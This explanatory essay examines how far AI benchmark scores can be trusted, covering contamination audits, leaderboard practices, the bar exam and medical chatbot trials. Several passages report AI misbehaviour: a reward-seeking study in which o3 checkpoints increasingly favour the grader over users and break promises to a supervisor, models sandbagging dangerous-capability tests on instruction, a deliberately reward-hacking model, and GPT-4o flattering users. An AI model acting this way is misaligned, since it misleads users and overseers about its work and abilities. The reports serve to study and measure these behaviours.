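In the 2022 experiments, the language models drifted towards outputs that the proxy scored too highly. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because such a model behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

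Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages describing a world in which graders reward one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then counted how often each copy used the first style:

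grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

A model that sides with its grader has a large positive gap, and one that sides with the opposing party has a negative gap.

They applied the method to several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour trended upward over the run. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against developers, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the job without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version was much less affected. In another test, a late version answered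 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that the grader would reward even ones.

To check the method, the researchers tested it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, that version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may hack out of habit, for instance by skipping difficult tests, without representing its grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects good behaviour to earn the reward. Reward-seeking does not necessarily make a capability score misleading, since a model seeking full marks in a mathematics exam still has to do the mathematics. The score misleads where the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, as they did over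 the odd number. Because the run left out safety training, the experiment does not show how strong reward-seeking is in the products people use.

### Why a benchmark can err in either direction

Goodhart's law explains only errors that flatter the system. Kapoor and colleagues set these beside errors in the opposite direction.

Tasks that suit a benchmark also suit reinforcement learning, and the two now overlap so closely that Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a platform for training them. Benchmark scores also overstate a system's ability when the tests leave out complications, such as a customer changing the requirements halfway through.

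Test scores can also understate ability, largely because of cost. Benchmarks usually have many tasks and a small budget for each. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, so a benchmark of 300 similar tasks would cost about $300,000 per model. Testers therefore set shorter tasks or stop the agent early. If a website's check for robots blocks an agent during a single long trial, a person can step in, but in a benchmark of hundreds of tasks this usually counts as a failure.

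Many benchmark flaws become visible only when a stronger model finds a shortcut, and by then dozens of older models have scores on the flawed version. If the makers correct the test, anyone who wants to compare new models with the older ones has to run all the older ones again.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. A hospital choosing software needs to know how the software performs on an ordinary day, and a high benchmark score may overstate that. The same score may understate what an agent could do with a generous budget and some human help, which is what a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know.

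### Do real tasks resist gaming?

The sceptical argument assumes that real tasks are harder to game than tests, so performance on them shows a system's true level. For example, a shop owner who commissions a website expects things that the written brief leaves out. The site should work on an old phone, the prices should be right, and another developer should be able to change it next year. A system trained to satisfy a list of checks has no list to work from here, and it cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody has built this site before. The owner will also use the site for months, which will reveal many faults that a first inspection missed, and a dissatisfied owner can refuse to pay or go elsewhere.

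This is a good argument about one website, but it weakens once somebody uses websites as training material. Suppose an AI company collects 100,000 cases in which clients accepted or rejected a site, and trains its model to win acceptance. The clients' approval is then a proxy, like the one in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and training will favour anything that clients tend to overlook. SWE-bench Verified went through a similar change when its makers turned real problem reports into automatically graded test items. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people often report results from a version that uses an automated judge.

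Real tasks also have graders, and graders can be misled. The psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar problem with social statistics decades ago. Campbell's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, is that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In an early AI case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people giving the feedback could not tell the difference. Apple's reviewers, who check apps before they reach paying customers, approved the agent's app although its sound switch did nothing. A reward-seeking model could also mislead a client it has never encountered if it can work out what that client will check.

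The premise holds if nobody has trained the system on the judge's verdicts or a close imitation of them, and if the judge can detect the faults that matter before giving a final verdict. An unusual commission from an experienced client who will live with the result probably meets both conditions. Quick ratings of chatbot answers meet neither, because developers train on them and raters seldom check the facts. An independent, well-informed judge protects the result, and a test can have one too. A new exam, written in secret and marked by careful experts, may be harder to game than a real job with a hurried client.

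Training on real tasks can also be good. If the judge is thorough, a model that learns to satisfy the judge has learned to do the work. Where both conditions hold, success on a real task is hard to fake, but systems won't necessarily do worse on real tasks than on benchmarks. An agent with more time and money than a benchmark allows may do better.

### Ranking systems and measuring their level

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the critics' charges, including gaming, overfitting and misleading comparisons between people and machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers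 who competed over flawed tests made real progress. His book's explanation is that a benchmark can rank systems correctly even when the scores themselves mean little elsewhere.

The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems name the object in a photograph. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their systems on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. One of the best systems dropped from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in deep learning in 2012, from 56.5% to 44%. Yet the order of the systems hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

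new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

The newest systems lost slightly less on fresh images than the older ones, because each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. This is evidence against the simplest version of the gaming explanation. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest systems should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and found that they could recover the original scores by choosing the easiest images from their pool. Much of the drop later turned out to reflect a statistical bias in how they had selected the new images. Correcting for it cut the typical drop from nearly 12 points to between 3 and 4.

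The original scores were still a poor guide to how machines compared with people. Shankar and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that humans did equally well on the old and new images, while every system did worse on the new ones. A comparison on the old images alone would have overstated how well the machines did relative to people. News reports of an AI system beating doctors or lawyers in an exam make the same kind of comparison.

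Rankings can stay the same under much larger changes than a new set of similar photographs. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but drastically different in other respects. The main network designs, when trained on it, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But rankings do not always carry over. On four of six practical image collections, including photographs of diseased leaves and possible skin cancers, network designs that had brought large gains on ImageNet brought almost none. *HardMTBench* (2026) compared 22 Chinese–English translation systems on general and specialist texts. The correlations between the rankings ran from 0.68 to 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings differed most visibly in the middle of the table, where a buyer most needs the comparison.

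Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that researchers who defend benchmarks and policy specialists who attack them are often talking about different uses of a score. A score can guide progress, like a compass, without certifying that a system is ready for a particular job. The dispute over hype is mostly about certification. An investor or employer who reads that a model passed the bar exam wants to know how much legal work it can do, and can't learn that from the fact that it ranks above last year's model.

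Even a benchmark's ranking of language models is fair only if their developers have prepared for it to about the same extent. That assumption was safer for ImageNet, because most of the competing image systems had learned from the same training photographs, so differences in their scores usually reflected differences in design. Today's language model developers choose their own training data and keep most of it secret. If practice on exam-like tasks adds ten points to one model's score and two to a rival's, the first model can rank higher even if it is weaker.

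## Audits of AI benchmarks and leaderboards

Companies keep most of their training data secret, but outsiders can inspect the tests. They have found leaked answers, leaderboards that let companies choose which results to show, and graders that make scores too low by failing correct work.

### Contamination and how researchers detect it

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the public internet, so test questions can end up in the training data by accident. Bean and colleagues consider this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers could check for it, but few say whether they have. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an October 2024 count in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

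Outsiders therefore look for signs in a model's answers. One method is to test the model on new questions of the same kind. In 2023 Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. Eriksson and colleagues recount that GPT-4 regularly solved the easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, around the time its training data ended, but none of those added later. The obvious explanation for the sudden drop is that GPT-4 had memorized the older problems.

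Most comparisons are less clear, because the new questions may simply be harder. If people take both tests as well, researchers can subtract the effect of difficulty:

inflation = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 65% and people's scores fall from 70% to 64%. Difficulty then accounts for six points of the model's 15-point drop, leaving nine unexplained. This calculation assumes that whatever makes a question harder for people makes it equally harder for a model, which is doubtful. Few audits of language models include such a human comparison.

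Researchers can also reword a question, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. If a model has memorized the original answer instead of learning the method, it should get the new version wrong. But language models are sensitive to small changes in presentation even without contamination. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of an earlier evaluation, HELM, the correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks and only 0.25 on four others. They attributed the difference to formatting, because HELM's prompts included example answers and theirs did not. A drop in score after rewording therefore shows that an ability is fragile, which matters to users, but it does not prove that the model had seen the question.

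The most conclusive way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's hidden answers is to ask it for something it could get only from them, such as the exact wording of a solution. Some benchmark makers also put a canary string in their files, an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers filter the files out of their training data. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on the files. This kind of recall shows exposure, but not how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

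### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark on which top scores doubled to 80% in a year, is the best-documented case. Each item comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and pairs a problem reported by a user (an "issue") with a programmer's proposed fix (a "pull request"). The original SWE-bench (2023) contains 2,294 such pairs from twelve Python projects, including only fixes that the projects had accepted and that added or changed tests.

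An agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human solution, known as the gold patch, or the tests used to grade its work. It gets no credit if any test fails.

Many of the original SWE-bench items were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each one, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

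In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that about 87% of those 500 items are bug fixes. The reviewers had estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the items and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Those estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" fixes, only one took less than that. Nearly half the items come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

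The choice of scaffold also affects the score. GPT-4o scored 23% with one and 33% with another. Brand and Denain concluded that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That is a useful skill, but software engineers also design systems, deal with vague requests and work on private code that no model was trained on.

### Mistakes in the marking

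The best-known early audit, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), examined 251 patches that SWE-agent, an agent using GPT-4, had written and that had passed the original benchmark's tests. For 82 of the patches, the issue or its comments had already spelled out the solution. Another 78 were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the human fix, but passed because the tests were too weak. Counting only the remaining 91 as sound cut the agent's score from 12.5% to about 4%.

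Brand and Denain object to excluding the first category. Users who report bugs often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to, so an agent that reads the suggestion is doing what a programmer would do. With those 82 patches restored, the score is about 7.5% (173 of 2,294). That is still roughly two-fifths lower than the original score, partly because the researchers could not confirm from the logs that 35 supposedly successful patches had passed every test. These results concern a much weaker agent than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

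Weak tests also inflated the scores of other agents. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the grader ran only the test files that the human programmer had changed, so a patch could break something elsewhere and still pass. Discounting the incorrect patches lowered scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each item, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the items.

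Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. In one item, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the human programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three even though the item describes only one.

The flawed items amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%.

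Some models seemed to use information that the tasks did not provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5, which could see the answers, question three other models for up to 15 turns per item. All three produced details they could only have learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers, when given only an item's identification number. These examples show that the models were trained on some of the 500 items, but OpenAI did not say how many each model had memorized.

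In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 27.4%, and one by human engineers put it at 34.1%. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

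Those figures are hard to reconcile with honest problem-solving alone. In the agent-led review, 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that were too lenient, and another 23.3% had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed every task in the second group would score at most 76.7%. Unless OpenAI labelled some sound tasks as broken, the best models must have met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong. They may have inferred some of these requirements from the surrounding code and memorised others. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April had already carried a footnote about evidence of memorisation on this benchmark.

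Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail, with a second score on any part of the test known to be cleaner. But companies are increasingly advertising results on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

### Reviews of benchmark design

The broadest survey of benchmark design, published by Bean and colleagues in November 2025, covers 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The team started with 46,114 articles and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A small language model screened out most of these, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection.

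The survey's most worrying findings are about how authors defined and sampled the ability they wanted to measure. More than a fifth of the articles gave no definition, and nearly half of the remaining definitions were contested. In 27% of cases, the authors chose at least some questions because they were easy to get. Only about a third of the articles compared models with people, and a similar share compared the results with a more realistic setting.

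Some of these judgements are uncertain, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. Most importantly, it examines how researchers design and justify their tests, so it can't show how far any score is inflated. A benchmark may be valid even if its authors never demonstrated that it is. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, although they think contamination has probably helped raise its scores.

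Design choices that have little to do with a test's subject can also affect rankings. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an automated judge, predicted similar rankings between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of which had appeared since 2023. They found these by starting with well-known critiques and following the citations in both directions. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. Because they selected papers for being critical, the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

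One of its examples is a medical system that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images that showed drains. No test questions had leaked, and nobody had cheated. The review also describes how scores can be deliberately lowered. In a 2024 experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and both did so while performing normally on other tests. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to try this.

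### Ratings by users

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no answer key to leak. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

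A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, leaving ties aside, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Since every score contains some luck, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will tend to look better than it is.

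The two sides disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but described its result inconsistently. In one place they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new votes came in.

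The researchers also ran a live trial in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between those versions. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the results fit Arena's account as well as the researchers'.

New votes correct for luck, but they do not help if a company picked or trained a version to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version to the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that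 ArenaHard uses an automated judge and only 500 questions, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has its own reputation to protect. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy in April 2026 still let companies test several versions, but Arena marked their scores as preliminary until enough people had voted after the release. Small differences at the top deserve caution in any case, because *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first.

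Ratings from ordinary use can go wrong in the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the release, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial comparing the two versions had responded well to the new one.

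This complicates the view of sceptics who regard real use as the honest alternative to benchmarks. The people rating the answers were real users with their own purposes, and their approval still rewarded flattery. However, users also noticed the problem within days, without any benchmark. They were quick to approve of a single flattering answer, but many changed their minds after using the model for longer.

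### Work that the tests leave out

Even a sound benchmark score may cover only a small part of the work people do. The most closely audited benchmarks test programming, but American employers pay about $564 billion a year to people in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with $870 billion for office and administrative support and more than $1.3 trillion for management.

GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, is among the broadest alternatives. It covers 44 occupations, whereas O*NET, the US government's occupational database, describes 923 in detail. GDPval also includes a little under half of the kinds of activity found across American jobs. Benchmark scores provide little direct evidence about the rest, so claims that AI can or cannot do that work need other evidence.

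### How much the scores are inflated

The audits measured score inflation on only a few benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 31 nearly impossible items that GPT-5.2 solved accounted for about six percentage points of its score. Weak tests had added an average of 4.5 points to the scores of some earlier agents. Both figures are small compared with the 40-point rise in top scores over a year, though nobody has measured how much memory helped on the sound items. Overly strict tests could also have lowered scores by as much as 16 points. These errors partly cancel out, and the audits do not show whether the final scores were too high or too low. The benchmark is no longer a good way to compare the leading models, because a few extra points may reflect better recall of the answers.

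Recent evidence from GDPval suggests a larger gap. Mercor, which measures AI performance, wrote new tasks for the 44 occupations in GDPval and compared models' scores on the new and original tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Mercor's tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
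| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder tasks or stricter marking could explain much of the fall in scores, and without a human comparison, their effects can't be separated from inflation in the original scores. But the fall differs between models by as much as 14 points, and the model with the lowest original score came first on the new tasks. This may be because developers prepared some models more heavily for the original set. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it supplies AI laboratories with human experts and sells evaluation data. A laboratory that trains on similar material from Mercor might do better on Mercor's tasks.

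Only the company that runs Arena has estimated the effect of luck on scores using realistic numbers of votes. Its estimate is 11 points, which would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest to about 52%. No one has measured how much companies gain by tailoring models to Arena's voters. The most extreme result is still GPT-4's on Codeforces, where it solved easy old problems but none of the easy new ones. That result covers one model on one kind of problem in 2023.

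## The same systems on exams and in practice

Even an exam without leaked questions or marking errors can be a poor guide to how well a system does the job. To test whether it is, researchers have to compare the system's exam results with what happens when people use it. They have done this most thoroughly in medicine, and less so in law and robotics.

### The bar exam and legal work

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the version that most American states use, and put that score at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez disputed the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The percentile appeared to be based on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. GPT-4 would have placed at about the 68th percentile against July candidates and about the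 62nd against first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it would have placed at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's written work.

GPT-4 had still passed the exam comfortably. Martínez's correction changed the people it was compared with, and matching a typical newly qualified lawyer's score was remarkable for a computer program. But the score did not establish whether GPT-4 could do that lawyer's job.

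The best-known failure of AI in court is weaker evidence about GPT-4 than people often assume, because it involved an older model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The lawyers first cited the opinions on 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested AI products sold to lawyers. Westlaw's AI research tool hallucinated on 33% of legal queries, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a review of AI failures (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026). That figure includes invented cases, wrong answers, and real citations that did not support the point. The researchers deliberately put false premises in some of the questions.

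Newer tools have been more helpful to the people using them. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with the legal product Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 had mostly failed to do in earlier trials. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material. Those using Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, handed in about as little as students working without AI.

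Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that leading models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. These results are useful, but they are still exam scores, and they don't show how a model would handle a client who arrives with a complaint and a box of papers to sort through.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

GPT-4 also did well on medical exams. In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that it beat the pass mark on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 percentage points. Andrew Bean, who led the survey of 445 benchmarks, then led a randomised trial at Oxford to test whether this kind of knowledge helped ordinary people. The team posted the results as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published them in February 2026.

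For the trial, the researchers selected 1,298 participants to reflect the UK's adult population, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Each read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man's severe headache after a night out or a new mother's constant breathlessness. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for instance see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any other method they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine.

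When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time. The models alone chose the right next step about 56% of the time, and people using them did so about 44% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines named the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

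The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three ways the exchanges failed. Participants often did not know which facts the chatbot needed. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different descriptions. They also mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

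A person using a chatbot can therefore go wrong at two points:

P(right answer) ≈ P(chatbot names the condition) × P(person accepts it)

Suppose the chatbot names the condition in two conversations out of three, and people accept it half the time. Ignoring people who would have got the answer anyway, only a third end up with the right answer, even though the chatbot would have got nearly every case right from the full description. Giving the chatbot more medical knowledge would barely change the result.

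One pair of conversations suggests that the users are not solely to blame. Two people described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other wrote "terrible headache" and left out how suddenly the pain began. A doctor would have asked about that, but GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could kill someone with that condition.

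The participants were not ill but were working from a description, so they could not answer a follow-up question by checking how they felt, and they had less reason to persist than a frightened patient would. The trial also used models from late 2024. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports the narrower conclusion that giving the public a general-purpose chatbot did not help them judge symptoms. It did not test a system built to interview patients as a doctor would.

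### What an exam takes for granted

A licensing exam tests only some of the skills a doctor or lawyer needs. The examiner has already identified the question, collected the facts and removed most of the irrelevant ones. Human candidates have usually learned to do these things themselves, but a language model may not have.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a usable clinical question. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

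In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with short, misspelled messages. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was a message about chest pain, to which all three models replied with warning signs and questions. Another patient wrote about throwing up and suspected food poisoning. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing strangely, signs of a life-threatening emergency. The replies were much more cautious when the patient sounded alarmed than when the patient had misjudged the danger.

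The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most urgent questions first. The number of first replies that gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from 9 of 12 to none. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The instruction got the models to ask questions before giving advice, but did much less to get them to ask about the missing fact. With only four cases and one run per condition, these results show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

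*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines a larger sample of failures, though from older models. It covers 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the wrong answer over several turns. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it had enough information but hedged or recommended general tests instead of committing to a diagnosis.

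An exam can also distort the result if the model isn't allowed to ask questions. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure came from 64 answers to variants of just four written cases. The model had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask for more information.

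The answer format also changed other models' results. In an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The exam format seemed to understate the model's ability here, but the pattern reversed on the original study's four emergency cases, where six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% in free text. All of the free-text answers marked as under-triage recommended care the same day, which the graders counted as one level too low. Many also depended on something the patient still had to check, which makes them hard to grade fairly without letting the conversation continue.

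### Chatbots that conduct the interview

If much of the Oxford gap came from missing information, a chatbot that asks for it should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The versions differed in their instructions, so developers can evidently recover some of the lost performance without a more capable model.

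Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Reviewers who did not know who had written each list found the participant's reported diagnosis in the top five significantly more often on the chatbot's lists. This comparison favours the chatbot, because the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The researchers also relied on diagnoses that participants said they had received from a healthcare professional, and only 1,228 participants reported one. The list only had to include the right diagnosis, which is a lower bar than in the Oxford trial, where the person had to end up with the right answer.

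*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found a similar benefit in a less risky task. The researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the specialised versions more comprehensive than the plain chatbot and about as safe, and people who used the specialised versions more often felt prepared.

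*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's system for medical interviews, with 100 patients in Boston. AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched live and could stop the conversation, but never needed to. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Independent clinicians rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the doctors who saw the patients, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

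The study shows that AMIE's skill, first measured with actors playing patients, can carry over to a real clinic. It is weaker evidence of how AMIE compares with an unaided doctor, because the doctors had AMIE's summary and list before they met the patient. The patients were also a selected group, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and people who could not use a computer. Rare dangers also remain possible, even though none of the 100 conversations needed stopping. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

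### Utah's prescribing pilots

After a trial, somebody has to decide whether to let the system work without a doctor watching. Utah is deciding this in stages. A state programme lets Utah waive some licensing rules so that companies can test AI on real patients under supervision.

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician.

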